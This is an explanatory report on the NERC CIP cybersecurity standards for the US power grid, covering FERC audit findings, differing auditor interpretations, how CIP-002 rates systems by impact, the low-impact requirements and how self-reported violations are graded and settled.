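FERC-led audits use similar methods. In fiscal 2025, FERC staff requested data and held web conferences before visiting utilities virtually and in person. They interviewed managers and the people who did the daily work, watched them demonstrate their procedures, and inspected equipment in the field. They checked samples for some requirements. They also recommended security practices that the standards do not require.

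In 2024, 2025 and 2026, FERC staff concluded that most of the protections they examined met the requirements but that some possible violations and security risks remained. FERC does not publish the number of violations, so "most" could mean a narrow majority or nearly all, and outsiders cannot tell whether utilities are improving.

In 2025, staff found that some utilities had handed compliance work to contractors without checking that the contractors did it. One utility had hired a company to keep its firewall rules current and remove unnecessary ones, but the company never did, which left unneeded connections open in both directions. At another, a vendor missed the 24-month test of the system that controls door access, and the utility had no good way of noticing. A third left a contractor to scan for vulnerabilities, interpret the results and decide what to fix first, and took no part in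 the analysis.

The firewall case is good evidence that auditors check more than paperwork, because they found unnecessary routes into a network that an attacker could also have found. The vulnerability assessment shows why a completed report may be misleading. Someone had done the scans, but the utility's own engineers had not considered which weaknesses mattered most to the grid.

FERC's findings on cloud services are less clearly about security. One utility used a cloud service to run its door-access system. Another used one to authenticate users logging in remotely to devices inside the electronic security perimeter. Neither had a written agreement dividing responsibility for protections, and neither could prove that it met CIP-004 and CIP-010.

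The missing agreements were a real weakness, since each side could assume that the other was handling a problem. But much of the difficulty lies in the standards, which do not mention cloud services. A utility has to show background checks for people with access and a record of how each system is set up. A cloud provider may not share either, and it probably would not allow an active vulnerability assessment. FERC staff acknowledged that utilities had no clear way to comply. They also found that some products that vendors advertised as CIP-compliant met only some of the requirements. A utility could therefore fail an audit over a cloud service more secure than the equipment it replaced, or buy an insecure service because the vendor promised compliance.

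FERC's report for fiscal 2026, released on October 13, 2026, added AI tools to the list of concerns. Its other two lessons dealt with which systems utilities had registered and how they had rated them. Staff found AI tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot increasingly common in networks covered by the CIP standards, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Utilities generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access. Staff linked the issue to the parts of CIP-004 that cover approving and revoking access and protecting sensitive system information.

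In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, Keirsten Brager argues that an approval can go out of date even if the utility changes nothing. Suppose a utility approves an AI assistant that can read maintenance records. The vendor later adds a feature that lets the assistant edit the records, or replaces the model under the same product name. CIP-010 requires utilities to record details such as operating systems, installed software and patches, but a model update on the vendor's servers may not change any of these.

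This argument follows from the way CIP audits work, though FERC staff did not make it. An auditor who checked the file would find a valid, signed approval for a tool that no longer did what the approver had agreed to. To catch the change, the auditor would have to ask what the tool can do now and have someone demonstrate it.

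## Why auditors read the same rule differently

Two auditors can disagree about whether the same evidence satisfies a rule. A utility in Texas and one in New England also answer to different Regional Entities, so a pass may not mean the same thing in both places. How much auditors disagree depends largely on the wording of the rule.

### Precise rules and flexible rules

A prescriptive rule specifies exactly what a utility must do, such as check for patches every 35 days. An objective-based rule sets a goal and lets the utility decide how to reach it. Prescriptive rules are easier to audit, but they go out of date.

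CIP-007, for example, requires passwords to have at least eight characters of at least three types, such as capitals, lowercase letters and digits, where a device can support it. An auditor can check this in the device's settings. But security specialists now often prefer passphrases, which are longer and simpler. "Summer26" satisfies the rule, although an attacker would guess it quickly. Five random words run together in lowercase fail because they use only one type of character, even though, if the words come from a list of 7,776, an attacker would face more than 4,000 times as many possibilities as with eight random keyboard characters.

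For *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, Sahin, Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 professionals in 2024 who had audited, implemented, advised on or drafted the CIP standards. One said the standards don't allow passphrases, which is slightly too strong, because a five-word passphrase would comply if it included a capital letter and a digit. But 16 of the participants thought that prescriptive rules could lead to insecure practices if NERC did not update them often.

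CIP-013 requires a plan for managing supply-chain risk but, beyond a few broad categories, doesn't list the risks the plan must address. Alrich called this the standard's biggest flaw. Suppose two utilities buy the same relays. One sends the manufacturer a security questionnaire and files the answers, while the other also tests a relay in its own laboratory. Both followed their plans. One auditor may accept the questionnaire, and another may ask how the utility knows the answers are true.

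Large utilities tend to like flexible rules because they have specialists who can design a program. Seven of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed said small utilities need step-by-step instructions instead. Six said flexible rules make audits longer and more tiring because utilities and auditors interpret them differently. A former auditor who had also worked for utilities preferred prescriptive rules because utilities don't want to take legal action when an auditor disagrees with them: "If we go to court, we already lost." Most of the participants had worked for utilities, so the interviews probably reflect utilities' frustrations more than auditors'.

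NERC (2026) was revising its supply-chain rules and planned a ballot from late May to early July. It asked utilities whether the draft was clear and auditable.

### What counts as "programmable"

Before applying these rules, a utility has to decide which of its devices they cover. The standards' basic unit is the "Cyber Asset", which NERC defines as a programmable electronic device. When FERC approved version 5 in 2013, it also approved nineteen new or revised definitions, but "programmable" was not among them. Alrich, who attended many of the drafters' meetings, writes in *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?* that they had convinced themselves the word had a generally accepted meaning.

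NERC interpreted the word "programmable" in two different ways in early 2015. An example is a meter whose alarm thresholds staff can adjust, but whose built-in software nobody can replace in the field. In January, a draft NERC guidance note treated such "configurable only" devices as not programmable, which put the meter outside the standards. In April, a NERC memorandum counted any electronic device "capable of executing a set of instructions", which brought the meter back in.

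Utilities then got conflicting answers about whether they had to follow the memorandum. *The News from SPP and WECC, Part I* (Alrich, 2015) reported on two industry meetings that June. Auditors from several regions said the memorandum was not mandatory, though a utility that ignored it would need a good explanation. At the western region's meeting, utilities heard that NERC had decided to withdraw it. A week later, a NERC official said it remained in effect and was "auditable". Utilities that disagreed could request a formal interpretation or a new definition, but either would take years, and they had to comply in 2016.

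The answer affected a lot of equipment. Kevin Perry of SPP, which was then a regional auditing body, said the January reading could have let utilities exclude relays and other devices, leaving much of the grid unprotected. Alrich had found nobody who planned to use it that way, but conceded that utilities might eventually have done so. He also objected that if NERC wanted a new definition to prevent this, it should have put one to a vote, as its own rules require.

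Nobody has formally settled what "programmable electronic devices" means in the definition of a Cyber Asset. In 2026, Alrich wrote that auditors and utilities had reached a general understanding but had never written it down, so auditors could still change their minds. NERC's *CIP Definitions Final Draft* (2024) revised the definition but kept that phrase, and FERC approved the revision in March 2026.

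A course advertisement from SANS, a security training company, describes a previously compliant utility whose audit goes wrong over this phrase. The story is illustrative and helps sell the course, but its author was FERC's technical lead on version 5 and calls such cases common.

### Differences between regions

In 2015, New England's grid operator emailed utilities about equipment that steadies a generator's voltage. According to Alrich (2015), the operator told them that NPCC, the Regional Entity, expected certain generators to apply medium-impact protections to the link that reports this equipment's status. NPCC had interpreted the standard for itself, and utilities learned of its interpretation secondhand. The case does not show that other regions disagreed.

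Individual auditors vary too. One consultant told Sahin and colleagues that some play "gotcha games" while others help utilities find solutions, and many participants complained about gaps in auditors' technical knowledge. All of this evidence comes from single cases and recollections, so it can't show how often two regions would reach different verdicts on the same facts. A better test would be to give auditors from all six regions the same file and compare their findings.

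NERC has several ways to make audits more consistent, but most of them do not bind auditors.

| Method | What it does | How far it binds an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Shared worksheets | List the evidence to request and the points to check for each requirement | Weakly, because auditors must judge compliance by the standard's wording, not the worksheet's |
| Practice guides | Advise regional staff on how to approach a subject | They guide an auditor's judgment but cannot add requirements |
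| Endorsed guidance | Gives utilities examples of how to comply, often written by the industry | Auditors should defer to the examples, but the result still depends on the facts at each utility |
| Formal interpretations | Clarify a requirement after an industry ballot and FERC's approval | Fully, in every region under FERC's authority |
| Consistency reporting | Lets utilities tell NERC, anonymously if they wish, that regions are treating the same issue differently | Not directly; NERC can investigate, but a report does not overturn a finding |
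| Coordinated oversight | Puts one lead region in charge of a company that operates in several | It can give that company a single reading, but auditors of other companies need not follow it |

Of these methods, only formal interpretations settle a rule's meaning for everyone, but they are the slowest. Endorsed guidance is more practical, but Sahin and colleagues say NERC's guidance is infrequent and lacks formal standing.

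Informal advice carries even less weight. Slides in ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025) offered utilities practical advice but "not binding interpretations", and included the statement "We cannot tell you how to be compliant." This caution is reasonable because auditors who designed a utility's program would later have to judge their own work. But it means a utility may not learn how an auditor reads a flexible rule until the audit.

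### Gaps that remain under perfect compliance

Even if every auditor read a rule the same way, the rule could still leave a utility exposed. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined three security standards line by line: one for federal tax information, one for payment card data, and CIP-007. It identified 148 security problems that would remain even if an organization followed every word.

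Four compliance experts then judged 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36, which generally meant they had seen the problem in practice. They called ten plausible and rejected three.

| Standard | Problems found | Judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| CIP-007 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

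The evidence about CIP-007 is much weaker than the totals suggest, because a single expert judged that part. He had helped write many of the CIP standards, so he may have been inclined to defend them. Stevens and colleagues thought CIP-007 had the strongest controls of the three.

The expert confirmed only one specific problem, which was with event logs. CIP-007 requires utilities to keep these logs for only 90 days, but skilled intruders can stay in a network for years, so the record of how a break-in began may be gone by the time the utility discovers it. The expert explained that many grid devices can't store more, and that utilities are reluctant to add a separate logging system because it would be one more device to defend and audit.

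He disputed that utilities could avoid patching by naming no source for patches. In his experience, a utility had to identify a source for each item or prove that none existed. But he agreed that equipment no longer supported by its maker would probably stay unpatched.

The researchers found no rule anywhere in the CIP standards that requires utilities to keep a realistic test system for trying out patches, and they rated this CIP-007 problem as extremely high risk. The expert called this plausible. CIP-010 requires utilities to test changes to high-impact systems where feasible, but it lets them test carefully on the live system instead.

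Seven of the 21 problems came from vague terms such as "when feasible" and "unnecessary". These seven matter most for consistency between auditors. A utility might leave a USB port open because a vendor uses it twice a year, and auditors could disagree about whether the port is necessary.

All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, which makes such wording more important. A follow-up study, *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu et al., 2022), found that organizations add their own measures to fill gaps in compliance rules. Two utilities with identical audit results may therefore have very different security.

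### Exceptions for equipment that cannot comply

Stevens and colleagues objected to calling an insecure device "compliant" just because nobody could feasibly secure it. They proposed a third status, which would carry no punishment, so that auditors would know the device needed further precautions.

Since Order 706, a utility whose equipment can't meet certain requirements has had to apply for an exception, justify it and describe a substitute protection. The virtualization standards in Order 919 remove the application step. Their new exception, "per system capability", appears in nine requirements that already allowed exceptions and six that did not.

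NERC expected the number of exceptions to stay steady. The Edison Electric Institute expected more, because new rules may demand features that protective relays lack. FERC pointed out that no track record existed yet. It also noticed that the duty to provide substitute protection appeared only in NERC's petition and comments, not in the standards. So one utility might isolate an old relay behind a firewall while another did nothing, and each could argue that it had complied.

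FERC ordered the criteria partly so that auditors in different regions would treat exceptions alike, but it let NERC choose the format. If NERC puts the criteria in a guidance document, they may have little more force than its other guidance. FERC also declined to require advance approval, accepting that such a requirement could delay security improvements.

The annual report that FERC ordered may do more for consistency. It must count exceptions nationally and by region, and describe the substitute protections. If utilities in one region claim far more exceptions than similar utilities elsewhere, FERC will have a reason to ask why. The first report is due in mid-2029, a year after the standards become mandatory.

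### The proposed 100-series

NERC is also drafting a more flexible set of standards for cloud services, known as the 100-series. Utilities struggle to prove that cloud systems comply with the current rules. A post on Energy Central explained that this is especially hard for rules that auditors check device by device.

The new standards would run alongside the old ones, and a utility could choose between them for each system. Under the new standards, it would write a security plan to meet defined objectives, then show that the plan worked. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reported broad industry support but warned of more uncertainty about how to interpret the standards and possible trouble proving compliance at audits. A utility might also need contracts that require its cloud provider to keep and share evidence.

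NERC took informal comments on drafts of four of the standards from July 8 to August 21, 2026, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), a vendor's paper. The target for completing the project was the end of 2027. Alrich reported that balloting would not start before early 2027, and doubted that utilities would be using the standards before 2030.

He also expects another dispute over definitions, because the drafts apply to "BES Cyber Services and Systems" but define neither "service" nor "system". A typical software product contains hundreds of components. An auditor might want a utility to list each component as a separate system, while the utility lists only the product. This would be worse than the dispute over "programmable", because auditors would also have more to interpret in the objectives.

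Sahin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the objective is mandatory and NERC publishes optional detailed steps for meeting it. Small utilities could follow the steps, and large ones could show that their own methods work equally well. But auditors would treat the steps only as a reference and still judge the outcome, so a small utility could follow every step and fail. To make audits predictable, NERC would have to promise that any utility that followed the steps would pass in every region, and then revise the steps often enough that they did not become outdated, as the password rule did.

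## Which systems the standards cover

Most CIP requirements apply only to systems that a utility has rated medium or high impact. CIP-002, which governs those ratings, therefore limits what the other standards can achieve, and an attacker can start with a system that most of the requirements don't cover.

### When utilities chose for themselves

The first version of CIP-002 left each utility to name its own "Critical Assets" and then list the computers those assets depended on. A utility that named no Critical Assets had very little to protect under the standards.

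In a NERC survey covering the second half of 2008, only 31% of the organizations that responded had named a Critical Asset, and 23% had named a computer or device associated with one. Michael Assante, then NERC's chief security officer, reported these results in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, a letter to the industry dated April 7, 2009. He was not altogether surprised, because most of the smaller organizations on NERC's register had no equipment that would be a top priority for cyber protection. But only 29% of the companies that owned or operated power plants had named a Critical Asset. Among transmission owners, the figure was under 63%, so more than a third of the companies that owned high-voltage lines and substations had decided that none of them was critical.

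Assante suspected that utilities had started by assuming nothing was critical and then added items to the list. He suggested they start with everything on the list and remove an item only when they could show it didn't belong.

He also thought utilities were applying the wrong kind of engineering judgment. Engineers design the grid to survive the sudden loss of its most important single element, so almost any one substation can look dispensable. That reasoning works for storms and worn-out equipment, which rarely cause failures in many places at once. But an intruder could operate every device in one or more substations at the same time. The intruder could also misuse equipment instead of disabling it, which a study of equipment failures would not cover.

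In a 2009 letter, which the advocacy group Secure the Grid posted as *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter*, FERC noted that the survey gave a small company the same weight as one with many generating units. The 29% of generation companies that named an asset could therefore have owned most of the country's capacity or very little of it. FERC still called the problem serious. A post on Control Global, *The electric utility industry needs to address all of their critical assets* (2009), called Assante's letter "a scathing indictment of the electric industry".

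Assante asked utilities to repeat their assessments and said NERC would look into those that had identified no critical assets. The lasting fix came in Version 5 of the standards, which FERC approved in 2013. It replaced utilities' own judgment with fixed criteria based mostly on voltage, generating capacity and function.

### How CIP-002 works

The version in force in late 2026 is CIP-002-5.1a. FERC has approved two successors. CIP-002-7 accommodates virtualization, and CIP-002-8 also changes how utilities rate transmission control centers. FERC (2026) said in its order on CIP-002-8 that this version would take effect no earlier than CIP-002-7, which is due on July 1, 2028.

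NERC's *CIP-002-8* (2024), a draft that shows each change from the current text, sets out the process. A utility:

1. goes through its control centers, substations, power plants, equipment for restarting the grid, and certain automatic protection schemes;
2. finds the devices at each that could harm the grid within 15 minutes, and groups them into BES Cyber Systems;
3. compares each system with the criteria for high impact and then medium impact, and rates everything left over as low;
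4. lists every high- and medium-impact system, but only the sites that contain low-impact ones;
5. reviews the results at least every 15 months and has a senior manager approve them.

The 15 minutes start when someone uses a compromised device to do harm or when the device fails to work as it should, not when the break-in occurs. A relay still meets the test if malicious software sits in it for a year before opening a circuit breaker. Software that schedules next month's maintenance probably doesn't meet the test, even if an intruder could learn a great deal from it.

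Utilities may not exempt a device because it has a backup. If a control center has two identical servers, and the second takes over when the first fails, the backup protects well against a broken disk. But an attacker who finds a flaw in one server can use it on the other, so the utility has to judge each server as though the other were not there. The rule therefore includes Assante's point about simultaneous attacks, at least within a single site.

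The main criteria are as follows.

| Rating | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| High | Control centers that oversee a whole region, balance at least 3,000 MW of generation, or run certain medium-impact plants or substations |
| Medium | Systems that can affect at least 1,500 MW at one power plant; substation equipment at 500 kV or more; substations between 200 and 499 kV that score more than 3,000 points; generation control centers that handle at least 1,500 MW; automatic systems that can cut off at least 300 MW of customers |
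| Low | All other BES Cyber Systems |

Some equipment gets no rating. The standards don't cover local distribution, and CIP-002 also exempts communication links between separate electronic security perimeters. Nuclear plants follow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's security rules.

The utility also decides how to group its devices. It can treat a plant's whole control system as one BES Cyber System or divide it into several. NERC warns in its draft that very small groups create needless paperwork and very large ones are hard to monitor. At a power plant, the grouping can also affect the rating if it reflects a real division of control.

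### A power plant and a substation

In a 2,000 MW power plant with four 500 MW units, a control system that can shut down all four units rates medium. A system that can shut down any three also rates medium, because three units total 1,500 MW and the rule covers systems that can affect 1,500 MW or more. A system that controls two units can affect only 1,000 MW, so it rates low.

If the owner gives each unit its own control system, with nothing shared between them, each system can affect only 500 MW, and all four rate low. The plant produces as much power as before, but most of the CIP requirements no longer apply to its control systems.

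Substations are scored by the number and voltage of their lines. Each 345 kV line adds 1,300 points and each 230 kV line adds 700, while lines below 200 kV add none. A substation in this voltage range is medium impact if it scores above 3,000 and its high-voltage lines connect it to at least three other substations.

| Lines at the substation | Points | Rating, if it connects to three others |
|---|---|---|
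| Four at 230 kV | 2,800 | Low |
| Two at 345 kV and one at 230 kV | 3,300 | Medium |
| Three at 345 kV | 3,900 | Medium |
| Ten at 138 kV | 0 | Low |

This score is based on power lines, so a utility cannot lower it by rearranging its computers. At a power plant, the rating depends on what each computer system can affect, so new wiring can change it.

The points measure a substation's place in the network and reflect little about the customers who depend on it. *The Lighthouse*, the newsletter of the Regional Entity ReliabilityFirst, gives the example of the substation that serves Heathrow Airport in London. A transformer fire there cut the airport's power for 18 hours and disrupted flights around the world. ReliabilityFirst thinks the substation would probably rate low under the CIP standards. That rating would fit the standards' purpose of keeping the wider grid stable, but a foreign government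 choosing targets may care more about the airport.

### When splitting a system reduces risk

Splitting the power plant's controls can make the grid safer. Operators keep reserves for the sudden loss of a large generator, and they can handle losing one 500 MW unit much more easily than losing four. If an intruder who breaks into one unit's controls cannot reach the others, the owner has removed the danger that the 1,500 MW threshold was meant to address.

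The same change frees the owner from patching deadlines, vulnerability assessments and many other requirements, so each unit may become easier to attack. Suppose the shared system, with medium-impact protections, has a 1% chance of being successfully attacked in a given year, and each of the four systems has a 3% chance after the split because the owner spends less on security. These odds are invented to show that the result depends on how much the risk to each system changes.

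The grid as a whole is better off if the four attacks are independent, because the chance of losing all four units during the year falls from 1% to less than one in a million, even though the chance of losing at least one rises to about 11%.

But if all four units use the same vendor's remote-access service, one stolen password could give an attacker access to every system. The chance of losing 2,000 MW would then be 3%, three times what it was before the split, even though each unit's systems would be rated low impact.

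An auditor needs to know what the four units still share. A network diagram showing a firewall between each pair of units helps, but staff may also use one login server, backup system or maintenance laptop for all of them. Identical control software is a less obvious problem, because an attacker who knows a flaw in one unit's system can repeat the attack on the others. Separating the units slows such an attack and gives defenders more chances to notice it, but it cannot make the risks to the four units fully independent.

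Separating units is avoidance when it changes the paperwork but still lets an attacker reach all of them by one route. The owner's motive is a poor guide, because a company may separate its units well even if it only wants to escape the audit, or sincerely believe they are separate and overlook a shared password that gives access to all of them.

### What FERC's auditors found

FERC's staff accept that owners may separate a plant's units to bring its systems below 1,500 MW, but they view control centers differently. FERC's *2024 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2024) describes companies that had divided one control center into several, each responsible for less than 1,500 MW. Electronic controls separated the parts, which still shared a building and infrastructure.

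The staff said the companies had done this to reduce the compliance risk of a medium rating, and had not fully understood the limits on splitting. NERC defines a control center as "one or more facilities", so dividing the network inside one control center does not create several. Splitting is also risky in practice, because an intruder who reached a shared backup system might affect every part.

FERC advised treating everything inside the same physical boundary as one control center. This rule is easy to audit but is only a rough measure of risk, because well-separated networks can share a building, and two control rooms in different cities can depend on the same login server.

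The 2024 audits also found that some advanced firewalls guarding the network perimeter could fail "closed", blocking all traffic, including the data and commands operators need. Such a failure could affect the grid within 15 minutes. These firewalls do not count as BES Cyber Assets because they sit at the edge of the network. The companies had therefore labeled them correctly, and FERC could only recommend extra protections.

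A year later, FERC's *2025 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* described control centers running more than 500 small generators with a combined capacity of over 1,700 MVA. Many were below 10 MVA, and their owners had left them out when rating the control centers. One MVA equals one megawatt only under ideal conditions, but 1,700 MVA would exceed the 1,500 MW threshold in most ordinary cases.

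Small generators on local distribution lines are not part of the Bulk Electric System, so the standards do not cover the equipment at each site. But under the rule for generation control centers, all the power a center controls counts, wherever the generators connect. If a center controls 500 small generators, an attacker in its control room could switch them all off without visiting any site.

The 2026 audits found the same problem spread across several companies. According to Ampyx Cyber, staff found parent companies or contractors controlling generation for more than one operator from a single place. Each operator assessed only its own plants and rated itself low-impact, but their combined generation met the medium-impact criteria. In one of the two arrangements Ampyx Cyber describes, the parent company had not registered with NERC.

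For instance, if five operators each own 400 MW, each is far below the threshold, but a contractor that runs all five from one room controls 2,000 MW. An auditor who checked each operator's capacity figures would find nothing wrong. To discover the problem, the auditor has to ask who can send commands to an operator's generators, and which other operators' generators that person can also send commands to.

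Staff also found new "inverter-based" plants, a category that covers solar, most wind and battery sites, that had begun commercial operation before their owners had rated their systems. Some of the owners had not yet registered. Several were waiting until every phase of a project was complete. One had operated above the size threshold for more than a year before it registered.

Lessons about CIP-002 appear in eight of the ten annual sets that FERC staff published from 2017 to 2026. In 2017, staff told companies to count all the generation they owned, including generation outside the Bulk Electric System, and they made much the same point in 2025. Without published counts, the repetition can't show a trend, but it does show that fixed criteria did not end the problem Assante described. Utilities can no longer declare a large plant unimportant, but they can still misjudge what a control room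 can reach.

NERC's scale for grading violations gives utilities only a rough incentive to consider every site. If a company has 40 or fewer sites, failing to consider one or two of them is graded at the lowest of four severity levels. The grade depends on how many sites the company missed, not how important they are, although regional staff can consider importance separately when they judge the risk.

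### What low-impact systems must do

A low rating still carries some duties. Under CIP-003-9, a utility must:

- remind staff about good security practice at least every 15 months;
- control physical access according to need;
- allow only necessary network traffic into and out of each site;
- keep and test a plan for responding to cyber incidents;
- check laptops and portable drives for malicious software before connecting them;
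- know when vendors are connected remotely, be able to cut them off, and look for malicious traffic on those connections.

These are sensible basics, but for its low-impact devices the utility does not have to patch on a schedule, assess vulnerabilities, check employees' backgrounds or keep an inventory. The requirement to look for malicious traffic applies only to vendors' connections, so it does not cover an intruder who uses a stolen employee password.

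FERC approved a stronger version, CIP-003-11, on March 19, 2026. A NERC team had reviewed the low-impact rules and reported in October 2022. According to FERC's *Order No. 918* (2026), the new standard follows the team's recommendations by adding three protections for sites that outsiders can reach over a network. Utilities must confirm the identity of remote users, protect passwords and other login information in transit, and look for malicious traffic on all connections into or out of a site.

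FERC gave two reasons for concern about low-impact sites. An attacker could strike many at once, with a combined effect much greater than any one site's rating suggests, or could break into a low-impact system and use it to reach a medium- or high-impact one. The second reason resembles Joe Weiss's longstanding complaint that cyber risk depends more on communication than on size. Government hackers have already broken into small sites.

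The new protections partly address both dangers. Strong checks on remote users make one stolen password less likely to open many sites, and monitoring all traffic may help a utility notice an intruder moving between systems. But neither requirement changes the rating method, which still treats each site mostly separately. A hundred similar wind farms that use the same remote-access product therefore all rate low, regardless of their combined output.

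Two members of the public told FERC that the standard was too weak. Tammer Haddad called it a "detection-only approach" and wanted regional security centers, help for small utilities and requirements for responding to an intrusion. Michael Ravnitzky asked for response deadlines and for barriers to keep an intruder from moving through a network. FERC approved the text unchanged, as NERC and the industry's trade associations wanted.

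Utilities already need an incident response plan for low-impact systems, so "detection-only" is a little unfair. But FERC acknowledged that the standard doesn't explicitly require them to respond or repair the damage unless an incident disrupts a system. A utility could detect suspicious traffic, follow a weak plan and leave the intruder in place for weeks without clearly violating the standard. Haddad's proposal for a shared regional center might help a small utility with no security staff at night more than another requirement to watch traffic would. FERC encouraged NERC to work on response times. It said another of Haddad's ideas, a federal task force for small utilities, was outside the scope of the case.

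The change seems modest, judging by FERC's cost estimates. FERC expected the paperwork to take each organization about 154 hours and cost $14,938 over three years. It estimated another $19,000 in one-time costs for each of 406 small organizations. FERC applied the paperwork estimate to 1,673 organizations in the United States, although it counted 1,492 for the same month in another document. Most utilities can afford the total of about $34,000, but it would not pay for one full-time security analyst for a year.

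### NERC's roadmap

FERC had also considered ordering NERC to study new threats to low-impact systems. Ravnitzky wanted the study to trace how an attacker could use a small site to seriously affect the grid, and to propose ways to measure how well utilities detect and respond to intrusions. NERC and the trade associations objected that the study would duplicate work already under way, mainly a review called the CIP Roadmap.

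NERC published the roadmap in January 2026. Its staff compared the existing standards with newer risks, including network intrusions, cloud services, artificial intelligence and new kinds of companies on NERC's register. They then ranked possible changes by the size of the risk, practicality, and feedback from the industry and others.

According to the roadmap, most operational technology now lies outside the medium and high tiers. Patching rules, vulnerability assessments and most of the other requirements that auditors check therefore apply to a minority of the equipment. That share is likely to shrink as solar, wind and battery sites multiply, since many are too small to rate medium. Even so, most of the grid's power does not necessarily depend on lightly protected equipment, because a few large plants and control centers can matter more than thousands of small devices.

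According to FERC, the roadmap also identifies risks from remote access by outside companies, infrastructure that several organizations share or manage through the cloud, intruders moving between systems, and immature detection. It recommends better guidance on incident response and discusses multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, as a way to make it harder for intruders to move between systems. For low-impact systems, it favors changing the standards gradually, in order of risk, over further separate studies.

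These priorities fit the audit findings well. Shared control rooms, outside contractors and common remote-access tools are the main reasons a group of low-rated sites can be more dangerous than its ratings suggest. Ravnitzky's proposed study would still have been useful, because a ranked list of risks does not show which combination of small sites would cause a serious outage.

FERC accepted the roadmap as a reason not to order the study, even though the roadmap sets no fixed dates for its recommendations. FERC urged NERC to carry out the recommendations efficiently but gave it no deadline. The last round of low-impact changes took almost three and a half years from the review team's report to FERC's approval, and utilities then get more time to comply.

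## Self-reported violations and simplified settlement

Auditors check only a sample of a utility's equipment, so regulators rely on utilities to report most violations themselves. In return, regulators close most of these cases without a fine. This leniency may encourage utilities to admit mistakes, but it may also let them play down serious weaknesses. Self-reports cover only rule violations, and a separate rule requires utilities to report attacks.

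### Why utilities report themselves

In the first half of 2025, the Regional Entities received 863 reports of possible violations across all of NERC's standards. Utilities' own checks had caught nearly 80% of them, according to NERC's *2025 CMEP and ORCP Mid-Year Report* (2025). Audits and other outside monitoring caught the rest. In the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic region, utilities reported or logged more than 80% of the violations discovered in 2025, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Impact Report 2025* (2026).

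Many of the reports concern security. Five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025, compared with 89 for the most-reported standard on grid operations and planning, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026).

ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) reminded utilities that they are supposed to report any new violation immediately. Reporting before an audit is announced can also lower the penalty. NERC's *Notice of Penalty* (2019) describes an unnamed utility that agreed to pay $301,000 for ten CIP violations, all of which it had found while preparing for an audit and reported itself. The utility received credit toward a lower penalty for the three violations it reported before the Regional Entity sent notice of the audit, but not for the seven it reported afterward.

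The case also shows that "self-reported" doesn't always mean volunteered. The utility might have found those seven violations much later, or never, if no audit had been coming. NERC's 80% may include many similar reports, so audits probably expose more problems than their share of the findings suggests.

Audits rely on small samples, which catch widespread failures far more often than isolated ones, so the risk of getting caught mainly encourages utilities to report widespread failures. Leniency probably matters more for isolated lapses, because a compliance manager can admit them with just some paperwork. The incentive to report is weakest when a fault is serious enough to bring a fine but affects only a few devices, because an audit would probably miss it and reporting it could be expensive.

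### How regulators grade and close a case

Regional staff rate the risk of each violation as minimal, moderate or serious, based on the harm it could have done to the grid and how likely that harm was. The rating is separate from the four severity levels, which measure how far a utility fell short of a rule. The 2019 case included all three ratings:

- **Minimal:** The utility was late in cutting off a departing worker's access to places where it stored sensitive system information.
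- **Moderate:** Seven devices that controlled or monitored access to the network neither limited failed login attempts nor raised an alert about them.
- **Serious:** The utility failed to track security patches, check for new ones on time and act on those it needed.

Of the ten violations, regional staff rated two minimal, seven moderate and one serious.

The rating largely determines how regulators close the case. There are four main routes.

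| Route | In use since | Risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | 2015 | Minimal | The utility fixes the problem and pays no penalty |
| Find, Fix, Track and Report (FFT) | 2012 | Minimal or moderate | The utility fixes the problem and pays no penalty |
| Spreadsheet Notice of Penalty | 2011 | Usually moderate | NERC sends FERC a short entry for each violation, often with a small penalty or none |
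| Full Notice of Penalty | 2008 | Serious, or a group of violations that needs a fuller account | NERC sends FERC a detailed filing with the settlement and any penalty |

Utilities with good internal controls can also use self-logging. The Regional Entity first reviews how well the utility finds and corrects its own mistakes. If the Regional Entity approves, the utility can log violations that it judges to be minimal risk and submit the log periodically, instead of reporting each one separately. Regional staff still review the entries but presume that each will become a compliance exception.

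Most cases end without a penalty. NERC rated fewer than 10% of the violations it processed in the first half of 2025 as moderate or serious. ReliabilityFirst processed 301 violations between January 1 and July 23, 2026, and closed about 78% of them as compliance exceptions or FFTs, according to its *Risk and Compliance Committee Agenda* (2026).

### One missed patch

Suppose a vendor releases a patch for a server in a utility's control center. Staff see it at their regular check on April 1, so they have until May 6 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk another way. The engineer responsible forgets. On June 10, the utility finds during its monthly review of patch levels that the server is 35 days overdue.

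Staff install the overdue patch and check other devices for the same mistake. The utility then files a self-report through Align, the online system that NERC and the regions share, or adds the lapse to its log if it has permission to self-log. Regional staff ask what an attacker could have done with the flaw, whether anyone could reach the server from outside, what other defenses it had and whether the utility has made this mistake before. If the lapse affected a single server behind a well-configured firewall, they will probably rate the risk minimal and record a compliance exception. The utility also has to prevent a repeat, perhaps with an automatic alert a week before each deadline.

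Of the fixes utilities completed over the past five years, about 80% were done within six months of the problem being reported, according to NERC. An attacker could do a lot of harm in six months, though a utility may install a missing patch on the first day and spend the rest of the time improving its process.

The patching failure in the 2019 case was much more extensive, affecting every step of the process. The utility had already violated the same standard, CIP-007, under its current version and two earlier ones, and regional staff counted that history against the utility. By September 27, 2018, they had verified that the utility had fixed its patching. NERC filed the penalty with FERC seven months later. Because the $301,000 penalty covered all ten violations, outsiders can't tell how much of it was for the patching failure.

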